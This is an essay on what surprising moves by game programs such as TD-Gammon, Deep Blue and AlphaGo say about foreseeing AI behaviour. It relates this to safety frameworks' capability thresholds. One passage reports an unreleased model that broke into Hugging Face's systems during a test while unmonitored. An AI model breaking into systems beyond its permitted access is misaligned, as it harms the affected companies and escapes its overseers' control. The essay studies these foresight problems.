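# What surprising moves by superhuman game programs show about whether AI behavior can be foreseen

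## What surprising play is said to prove, and how to test it

A superhuman game program can beat the best human players on even terms, though it need not play perfectly. Such programs exist for draughts, chess, Go and other games, and some have made moves that experts did not expect and at first took for mistakes. The best known is move 37, which AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in a Go game in March 2016.

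Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat these surprises as evidence about AI in general. They argue that if lifelong experts could not foresee a move on a small board with fixed rules, nobody will foresee what a more capable system does in the wider world. Games are among the first tasks at which machines surpassed every person, so they provide the longest record of people trying to anticipate a more capable system.

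### Why lists of dangers depend on foresight

AI developers publish policies that list in advance which dangerous abilities they will watch for in new models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counts twelve developers with such policies. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add protections.

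In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm that way. The paths fall into four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a joint area for automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities those paths require.

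That inference depends on the list of paths being complete. If a path that nobody thought of needs fewer abilities than any on the list, a model could pass every test and still be able to take it. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by continuing to look for further areas of risk and by monitoring its models after release.

In 2026, OpenAI had a different kind of trouble with its own list, the three areas of ability tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." In August, OpenAI announced that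 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Yet OpenAI's framework already covered hacking. The company's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, may meet a cybersecurity threshold in that framework. So OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger but misjudged how far one of its models had come. A true gap would be a danger missing from the framework entirely, and the game evidence is supposed to show that such gaps are likely.

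### Chess, Go and how a program chooses a move

In chess, two players move six kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop.

In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players score points for the area they control, and White gets a few extra for moving second. The player with more points at the end wins, even if only by half a point. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap.

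AlphaGo and the later programs based on its design, some of which also play chess, combine two neural networks with a tree search. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing or, if it learned from human games, of being the move a human would choose. The value network estimates who is likely to win from a given position. The tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, using the two networks to focus on the promising ones. Many of the later programs replace the two networks with a single network that has two outputs. Stockfish and most other leading chess programs use a different kind of search and a network that evaluates positions, but no policy network.

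A small chess position shows how the parts of an AlphaGo-style program work together. White has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a queen on d4 and a rook on d1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, a rook on a8 and a queen on a2. It is White's turn. White can force checkmate by moving the queen to d8, though the move looks like a blunder because Black's rook can take the queen and only the distant rook on d1 protects it. Taking the queen is Black's only legal reply, and White's rook then captures on d8 with checkmate.

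Suppose the policy network gives the queen move a probability of 2% and the most natural move 50%. Suppose also that the value network, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), rates the natural moves at 0 and any position where White is losing the queen at −0.8. The search examines positions one at a time, and each one counts as a visit. It always follows the move with the highest score:

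score = average value so far + c × policy probability × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant, say 1, and an untried move starts with an average of 0. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. After about 50 visits, the bonus is large enough for the search to try the queen move once. The move scores poorly, and the search doesn't return to it until more than 6,000 visits have passed. The search reaches the checkmate on its third try, at nearly 15,000 visits, and almost every visit after that goes to the queen move.

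The program finally plays the move with the most visits. With a budget of 1,000 it would play the natural move, and with 30,000 it would give up the queen and win. (These numbers are invented, and a well-trained network would recognise so common a pattern at once.)

A network learns to recognise such moves through self-play, in which the program plays many games against copies of itself. Training then shifts the policy network towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value network towards the results of the games. The policy network can then immediately propose a queen move that once took 15,000 visits to find, even if no person knows the trick.

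### Predicting a move, a strategy or an outcome

A novice playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move. The novice may have a rough idea of the plan, perhaps an attack on the king, and will almost certainly be right to expect a loss. Moves, strategies and outcomes are three different things to predict, and a person can fail completely at predicting one while being nearly certain of another.

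In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can guess a move only by looking for the best one, so the guess would be the same whichever man was playing. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only the predicted result. That prediction also depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is good enough to do it. An observer who did not know his goal could not predict the outcome this way.

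Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions but able to predict that it will reach its goal. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. It also makes an exception for very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people may already know the best play, in which case no program can surprise them with something better.

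Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a person predicting every decision, but they might still predict many. In the chess position above, a beginner can predict Black's reply with certainty however strong Black is, because only one reply is legal. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still beat chance. Someone with a copy of a program can also often get its next move by running the copy first with the same settings and random numbers, even if they are bad at the game. Yampolskiy goes on to conclude that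 perfectly safe AI is impossible. That conclusion also assumes that safety requires knowing each action beforehand, which the grandmaster's predictable win gives us reason to doubt.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to explain what an observer can infer from a surprising move. The observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The observer predicts both players' next moves equally well. But an unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that its search found something the observer missed, which is bad for its opponent, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer therefore can't judge skill from surprise alone and needs some other reason to think the player is strong.

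### Options that an observer has not considered

Failing to consider a program's move at all is a worse failure of prediction than choosing wrongly from ten moves that include it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. In practice, the agent's best option lies outside the set that the observer has considered. Whether an agent is uncontainable always depends on the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, but the novice still knows that it will not physically knock the board over.

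An agent can surprise an observer without being smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky points out that a program may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to handle, yet still be less competent than they are overall. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI are of this kind. Such anecdotes are poor evidence about superior intelligence, but they are still evidence against the belief that a list of possibilities is complete.

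Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because the observer cannot see why the option works even after being shown it. The standard example is an air conditioner. Someone from the tenth century could understand a proposal to cool a house by running stream water through it. But given an exact drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect cool air from it, because the design depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then.

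Whether a board game can be an example depends on the definition. In *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the same idea, the agent's strategies must run through "causal domains you can't currently model". Go doesn't meet that test, since the players know every rule. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, uses a looser test and finds the strong form in Go "on a small scale", because professionals saw AlphaGo's moves and still lacked the knowledge to forecast their consequences. (Yudkowsky wrote this during the match and later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated the piece.) The difference between the tests matters because more calculation can, at least in principle, show where known rules lead, but it could not have explained the air conditioner to someone who knew only tenth-century physics.

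### What a case must show

If the claim is only that people could not predict a *move*, the evidence must include a record of what they expected beforehand and an independent check that the move was good, such as analysis by a stronger program. Without that check, the move may have been a blunder. Even a case with both kinds of evidence proves little, because novices also fail to predict grandmasters' good moves.

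To support the weaker form of cognitive uncontainability, a case must show that experts had time to consider the position and and still left the better move off their list of candidates, rather than just ranking it low. Anyone can list all the legal moves in Go, since there are at most 361, so the test must use only the moves that experts thought worth examining. The strong form depends on whether experts can explain the move after seeing it. If they can do so an hour later, the case supports only the weaker form. If they still cannot after years of study with better programs to consult, it supports the strong one. The answer may also differ between an amateur, a champion and the people who built the program.

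Claims about *strategy* are harder to test because a plan can be described so loosely that the prediction can't fail. "Surround territory and attack weak groups", for example, fits almost any game of Go. Observers therefore have to say beforehand which plans they expect and in how much detail. These claims are still worth testing because strategy is the level closest to the safety policies. A "foreseeable path" to harm is a strategy, and a threshold derived from known paths fails if a model finds an easier one.

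Strange moves that lead to the expected win are evidence that *outcomes* are predictable. Only an upset counts as evidence against this, such as a heavy favourite losing, or an event that observers believed the rules made impossible. Whether observers could have foreseen the upset then depends on the tools they had. If a few days of testing against the program would have revealed the weakness, the result was foreseeable, even though no one foresaw it.

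## Programs that surprised their makers before 2016

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers (draughts) program that was one of the first to learn to beat its author. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that it could learn to outplay him in 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and further when a capture was pending. It scored each position it reached by multiplying each feature, such as the difference in pieces, by a weight and adding up the results. It then picked the move that led to the best score if the opponent always made the most damaging reply.

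The program learned partly by storing positions with their scores. If a three-move search ended on a stored position, the stored score in effect extended the search to six moves. The program also kept adjusting the weights of its features based on its games, some of which it played against itself. Samuel supplied the features, but the program determined how much most of them counted and whether they counted for or against a position. He refused to give it standard openings or other expert knowledge.

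He did decide one thing himself, that having more pieces than the opponent counts as good. He wrote that if this were reversed, the program would play "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

Samuel was not an expert at draughts, and with some practice he could beat the program again. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games against it by post. So the program was far from superhuman when it became the main example in an argument about whether machines can act in ways their makers can't foresee.

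### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People who had played against learning draughts programs told Wiener that the programs showed originality, both in unforeseen tactics and in the weights behind their strategy.

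Wiener conceded that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they would understand it too late for their criticism to be useful. A machine that works much faster than its operators may finish a task long before they understand how it did so. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country. He concluded that people who use such machines must be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

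Samuel replied in the same journal that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press had been presenting Wiener as a better-educated successor to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Arthur Samuel was still unpersuaded two decades later. In comments on Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, in a file dated 1981, he praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with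 Wiener's later papers.

Samuel and Wiener meant different things by "put in". Samuel meant that every move his program made followed from his instructions and the games it had played. Wiener was talking about foresight, and a person can give instructions without knowing where they lead, just as anyone can write down the rules of long multiplication without knowing the product of two twelve-digit numbers. Wiener drew this distinction himself a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he accepted that Samuel had in one sense built in everything the program did, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. That goes a little too far, because the defeats show only that Samuel could not foresee the program's moves. He knew that it tended to exchange pieces when it was ahead, because he had arranged for it to do so, and he could still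 lose to a calculation he could not match.

Give-away draughts supports both men. Samuel could point out that the programmer decides whether the program tries to win or to lose, and that no amount of learning changes this. Wiener could answer that a programmer who gets the sign wrong will have a machine that steadily improves at the wrong task. A draughts programmer would notice the mistake within a game and lose nothing, while the owner of the bottle factory notices too late. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions also concedes more than he seems to have wanted, since a maker may fail to anticipate the aims that a machine derives from its instructions. The two still disagreed about whether people would catch such mistakes in time, and a board game in which the program took about thirty seconds over a move could not settle that.

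### TD-Gammon and the experts' openings

Backgammon was a better test because its programs surprised some of the best players in the world. Two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a point with a single opposing piece "hits" it and sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on the same point are safe and stop the opponent from landing there.

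Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, became the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game when it defeated Luigi Villa 7–1 in 1979. Scientific American's *Backgammon AI* (1980) describes a play in the last game that surprised the program's programmers and won applause from the experts watching. But dice decide a good deal in a match that short, and neither the result nor the applause was a reliable guide to the program's strength. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class opposition, which made it at best a strong intermediate or weak advanced player.

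TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was much stronger. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates how the game will end from a given position. The program considers every legal move and plays the one that leads to the best estimate. The network started with random weights and played both sides, so the early games were very poor and could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60.

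The "TD" stands for temporal difference, meaning the difference between one estimate and the next. After each move, training changes the network's weights by this rule:

weight change = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × the sum, for k = 1 to t, of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) measures how much each weight affected the estimate at move k. The constant α keeps each change to the weights small. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later only 50%. The rule treats the later estimate as more reliable and lowers the earlier one towards it. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches the positions before that. If λ is 0.7, the position one move earlier gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so wins and losses gradually shape the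 estimates for positions many moves earlier.

Within a few thousand games, the network learned elementary tactics such as hitting and playing safe, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon to capture what experts think important, and the result beat every earlier program.

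By Tesauro's account, every numbered version of TD-Gammon used those handmade features. The program learned by itself how to weigh its inputs, but people had designed some of them, which was roughly also the case with Samuel's program. Robertie, who played 31 games against TD-Gammon in October 1991, famously claimed in *Learning from the Machine* (Robertie, 1993) that it had "no human knowledge built into it". That was true of Tesauro's first experiments but not of the numbered versions.

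For some thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which means using the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This leaves the piece exposed, but if the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon preferred splitting, using the 1 to move one of the two rearmost pieces from the 24 point to the 23 point.

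In 1992 Robertie published the program's analysis, a rollout in which a computer plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Splitting had the better average. A few leading players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost vanished from serious competition. TD-Gammon was still losing narrowly to top players when this shift began. It finished 13 points down over 51 games in 1991 and 7 points down over 38 games in 1992. A later version lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games.

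Tesauro's other example comes closer to an ideal record of what experts expected. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy piece and the other two to move a pair of pieces from his 11 point to his 7 point to block the opponent. Three world-class commentators approved of the play. TD-Gammon later recommended the same hit but would have used the other two moves to advance a pair of rear pieces from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts would traditionally have rejected this, because they considered the 21 point the better defensive post. A rollout scored the program's play nearly a tenth of a point higher than Sylvester's.

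The check was not fully independent, since TD-Gammon did the rollout itself and a blind spot in its play could have affected both sides of the comparison. Its estimates were also often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which was as much as the whole gain in Sylvester's position. The program still chose well because similar positions tend to have similar errors, which cancel when it compares them. Tesauro points out, however, that even weaker programs' rollouts had proved reliable in most ordinary positions. The tournament results came from people playing against people, but dice make a handful of successes weak evidence.

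Experts also learned from these moves that the 17 point was a much better defensive post than they had realised, and they applied the idea elsewhere. TD-Gammon's best surprises show that a community of experts can misjudge a move for decades, then understand it within a few years once a program plays it. This does not mean that every strange move deserved such study. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought the program had far better judgement than he did in complex positions, but found it clumsy in simpler ones that a person could calculate. Tim Wilkins, a reader of Robertie's book, described the program's new plays as "some good and some bad".

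### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase settles whether a move is good. It lists every possible position with a given small set of chess pieces, along with the result of perfect play from each position and the number of moves needed to reach that result.

A computer builds the table backwards from checkmate. If White's king is on g6 and rook on f8, and Black's king is on h8, Black is checkmated, so the computer marks the position as lost for Black. If the rook is on f1 instead and it is White's move, White can reach that lost position by playing the rook to f8, so the computer marks this one as a win for White in one move. If the rook is still on f1 but Black's king is on g8 and it is Black's move, the only legal move is king to h8. That leads to the win just marked, so the computer marks this position as lost for Black too.

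The player to move wins if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and loses if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The computer applies this rule repeatedly, marking positions as won or lost until it can mark no more, and the remaining positions are draws. If a capture leads to a smaller set of pieces, the computer looks up the result in a table it has already built. The process involves no judgement, and anyone with a correct program can repeat it.

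In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built the table for two bishops against a knight. Chess theory held that the defender could draw by reaching a certain set-up near a corner, a fortress that the attacker could not break. The table showed that the bishops generally win. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a programmer's note based partly on work by the grandmaster John Nunn, says that players had believed in the fortress for over a hundred years, although White wins from it in 45 moves. Other positions take up to 66. (Under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins exist only in theory.)

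Experts knew all the rules and had more than a century to study the position, but they still got the result wrong, which is rarer than failing to predict a move. They weren't quite unanimous, since in 1981, two years before Thompson's table, the English player Jonathan Speelman had listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw". The tables have confirmed most of the old verdicts on important endings.

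A larger reversal followed in 1991, when the Miami Herald's *Computer unravels chess knot* reported that Lewis Stiller, a graduate student working at Los Alamos, had used a supercomputer to show that a rook and bishop can beat two knights. Experts told the paper that people had believed the opposite for 300 years. The longest of these wins takes 223 moves to reach the decisive capture or checkmate.

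Nunn's work shows that people can sometimes make sense of such a win. A king and knight defending against two bishops can hold out in the corner for a while. White needs several moves to force them out, then has to play precisely to stop them from setting up the same defence in another corner. A player can remember this as a plan because each stage has a purpose.

In the very long wins, players who study the moves report long stretches where they can find no purpose of this kind. The pieces wander, and a position with 150 moves to go looks no more promising than one with 180. The table contains only results and distances. It may show that moving a rook to one square keeps the win and moving it to the next square doesn't, but the only explanation it provides is the enormous tree of moves that follows. This evidence consists of players' impressions, and nobody has proved that there is no shorter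 explanation.

Even a beginner who consults the table can play such an ending perfectly and foresee the result, though a grandmaster cannot say what the moves are for. This meets Yudkowsky's looser test for strong cognitive uncontainability but fails the stricter one, because the win doesn't depend on an unknown law. Anyone who only needs to know how the game will end can predict it from the table without understanding the moves.

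### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn to Garry Kasparov for no immediate return. Kasparov had only the board to judge the move by. In his account, quoted in Wei's *Chasm of comprehension*, he sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table" because he believed that computers valued material above all and could not understand a long-term sacrifice. He later learned that Deep Blue had simply calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. The move was good, but he had been wrong about how the program found it. He recovered to win the match.

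According to one story about the 1997 rematch, a program fault made Deep Blue play a meaningless move, and Kasparov took it for a sign of immense depth, which unsettled him for the rest of the match. Wei's version has one faulty move in the first game and another in the second, but Wei calls it "legend" and names no source.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move late in the first game against Kasparov, so it picked one at random. His account is credible because he was in a position to know, though he was speaking many years after the match. The claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match is speculation, because it depends on what Kasparov was thinking. He won the first game, and at the news conference after the match he traced his troubles to the second. He complained that Deep Blue's play in that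 game was so strong that he could not understand it, and he hinted that IBM's team had interfered. He had asked to see printouts of the program's calculations, and IBM had resisted. The claim that a fault affected the second game is little more than rumour.

If Campbell's memory is right, for one move Kasparov was facing something like RandomBlue, the imaginary player that picks its moves at random, and he could not have known this from the move itself. A strong player's record is a good reason to look for a purpose behind an odd move, but it doesn't guarantee there is one.

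The second game shows the same thing, though no bug was involved. Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts later showed he could have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king indefinitely. He explained afterwards that the program had played so brilliantly that he assumed it must have ruled this out.

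## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016

Nineteen years after Kasparov's defeat, professional Go players had the same trouble telling AlphaGo's brilliant moves from its mistakes. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described how the program worked and how it had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games they played the same week.

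Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles and was a far stronger player than Fan. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* reports that he looked at AlphaGo's five published games and predicted he would win 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that Go experts had found errors in those games, though Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two players equal chances. AlphaGo won 4–1. Google later wrote that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team.

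Most people got the outcome of the match wrong, but Lee's mistake was an ordinary one, because his evidence was five months old and the program had improved since then. In the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover and other members reported on a June 2016 talk by Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers. Huang showed that the version Lee faced was three to four handicap stones stronger than the one Fan had faced. Lee couldn't test the new version. DeepMind could, but was still surprised, probably because it had no opponent of Lee's strength to try the program on.

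### Move 37

AlphaGo had Black in the second game and played a shoulder hit at move 37. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge of the board. The opponent usually pushes along underneath and gains territory at the edge, while the attacker gains strength in the centre. Traditional teaching accepted this trade if the attacking stone was on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which offers the opponent more territory than players thought the central strength was worth.

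David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, was in Seoul for the match. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects surprising results from AI research, includes a 2020 interview in which he recalled that Go players suspected the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. On the English broadcast, the professional Michael Redmond set the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he assumed it could not belong there. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

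Marc Lanctot, another of AlphaGo's developers, watched from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games to the staff. Baker knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo. In an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Lanctot remembers that Baker was taken aback, paused, and then said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot adds that he did not grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction.

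Silver was speaking four years after the match and Lanctot was writing roughly ten years after it, when the move was already famous, and both had helped make the program. Their memories of the first reaction are still credible because they agree with what Redmond did live on air. Lanctot's account also shows that a room full of people could not see the point of the move, even though they knew how AlphaGo chose its moves, as Samuel did with his draughts program.

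Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 proved decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. His account matches how people described the game afterwards. But David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, says that modern programs' estimates of who is winning hardly change at move 37 or over the next few moves. By their evaluation, the move was good, but other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was not a mistake.

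A surprising move counts as evidence only if it was not a blunder, and analysis by stronger, independent programs confirms that Move 37 was not one. It did not turn the game in AlphaGo's favor, though. The commentators were wrong to think the shoulder hit was bad, but a professional may still have been right to prefer another move in that position.

The commentators' reaction is also good evidence for the weaker form of cognitive uncontainability, in which an observer hasn't considered the move. Someone who had considered it, even as an unlikely option, wouldn't think the stone had been misplaced. But commentators have only a few minutes between moves and spend them talking. Nobody asked a panel of professionals to study the position beforehand and list every move worth examining. With a quiet hour to do so, some of them might have included the shoulder hit.

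### How the search could reach an unlikely move

AlphaGo's search selects the next move to examine using the rule from the earlier chess example. The rule takes each move's average value and adds a bonus that favors likely but rarely tried moves. The bonus uses the probability that the policy network gives a move before any search, which Silver and colleagues call the move's prior probability. The constant c, which scales the bonus, was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

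AlphaGo evaluated a new position by averaging two numbers, both on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. One came from the value network. The other was the result of a rollout, in which a much simpler policy played the game to the end from that position, choosing each move in about two millionths of a second. A version that used both numbers won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

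The prior probabilities came from a network that DeepMind had trained to predict the moves of strong amateurs on an internet Go server. DeepMind also trained a copy of this network further through self-play, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the original, which imitated people. According to Silver and colleagues, this is probably because people choose from a varied range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. Variety helps because a search can quickly discard a bad move but may take a very long time to reach a good one to which the network gives a very low probability.

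Suppose that three natural moves have priors of 50%, 30% and 20%, less a sliver, and that the search values all of them at 0, an even game. A fourth move has a prior of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, but every position the search reaches through it has a value of +0.2, which means a 60% chance of winning. As in the chess example, an untried move starts at 0. With c = 5, the scores develop like this:

| Total visits | Score of each natural move | Score of the unlikely move | Visits to the unlikely move |
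|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10,001 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 0.06 | 0.20 | about 5,000 |

The search divides its first 10,000 visits among the natural moves in proportion to their priors. Their bonuses shrink as the visits accumulate, while the bonus of the unlikely move, still untried, slowly grows. At about 10,000 visits the scores meet, and the search tries the unlikely move once. It finds a value of +0.2, which raises the move's score far above the others, and nearly every visit goes there for a long time afterwards. The leading natural move has 5,000 visits when this begins, so the unlikely move overtakes it at a total of about 15,000.

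If AlphaGo's time had run out at 12,000 visits, it would have played the natural move, which still had more visits even though the unlikely move had a higher value. DeepMind had designed the match version to search longer whenever the most visited move and the highest-valued move were different. Without this extra search, a program will sometimes find a surprising move but not play it.

These numbers are invented, and the real search was more complicated. It rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, with a setting called the softmax temperature, which was 0.67 against Fan Hui. On the usual definition, a temperature below 1 makes unlikely moves even less likely. It would turn the 0.0001 in the example into about 1 in 570,000 and delay the first visit to that move accordingly. AlphaGo could still run enough simulations to get there. A single processor thread could run about 1,000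 rollouts a second from an empty board, and the version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

In the chess example, the queen sacrifice looked terrible until the search had found the checkmate behind it. If the first visit to the unlikely Go move had returned −0.1 instead of +0.2, the search would not have gone back to it until nearly 200,000 visits had passed. A move with a tiny prior therefore has to look good almost immediately. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey concludes that move 37 must have had a very high value to make up for its low probability. Bailey also points out that rollouts involve chance, so an exact copy of AlphaGo might not have chosen move 37 every time.

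Wu's view of the move fits this. He thinks nobody could find it by calculation alone, because there is no critical sequence of captures to work out. The stones that could follow are fairly obvious, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later. AlphaGo's search explored the move, but the favourable evaluation had to come from the value network and the rollouts.

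### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google reported that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The figure is often repeated in a shorter form. Google DeepMind, for example, now describes the move as having "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", without saying by whom. AlphaGo was evidently much more likely to play it than a human was.

The figure is the policy network's estimate of how often a person would choose the move in that position. It is a better record of prior expectation than exists for most surprises, because a program computed it from the position rather than relying on people's memories of being surprised. But the person being modeled is a strong amateur on a Go server, and more than a third of the training games were handicap games. The network had no particular information about what Lee or any other world-class professional would play.

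It is also hard to say how reliable such a small probability is. The best version of the network matched the human's move 57% of the time, which measures how good its first choices were. Checking its rarest predictions would require collecting many thousands of moves that it rated at about 1 in 10,000 and counting how often people played them.

If the 1-in-10,000 figure is right, move 37 carried about 13 bits of surprise, so guessing it was about as hard as correctly calling 13 coin tosses in a row. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a player placing stones at random would have chosen this one about 30 times as often as the network predicted a person would. Human players were avoiding the move, as one would expect if they had all learned a rule against it.

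However, human players avoid most other moves too. Suppose that 300 of the legal moves in a position each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, for a combined probability of 3%. A person who makes 100 moves in a game could play about three moves this unlikely, and spectators would see one in most games. This is an upper limit, because many of the 300 would be pointless and have far lower probabilities. Still, a rating of 1 in 10,000 does not by itself show that no human would play a move. The rating also does not measure a move's quality, since a beginner's blunder can have the same rating as an excellent move.

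People also singled out move 37 in hindsight, and the match had given spectators hundreds of chances to see something rare. The fifth game alone lasted 280 moves. Move 37 was remarkable for the combination of its rarity, the experts' certainty that such moves were bad, and later programs' evaluation of it as good.

A different network finds it quite ordinary. Wu reports that a recent version of KataGo's network, which learned from self-play and not from human games, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2 bits of surprise instead of 13. The move was unforeseeable for anyone whose expectations came from human Go in 2016, and an obvious candidate for a predictor with a different education. (Human players have since changed their own expectations by studying with such programs.)

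Three days after move 37, Lee Sedol played a move with the same rating, which is the clearest evidence that the figure was not a limit on human play.

### Move 78 and AlphaGo's mistake

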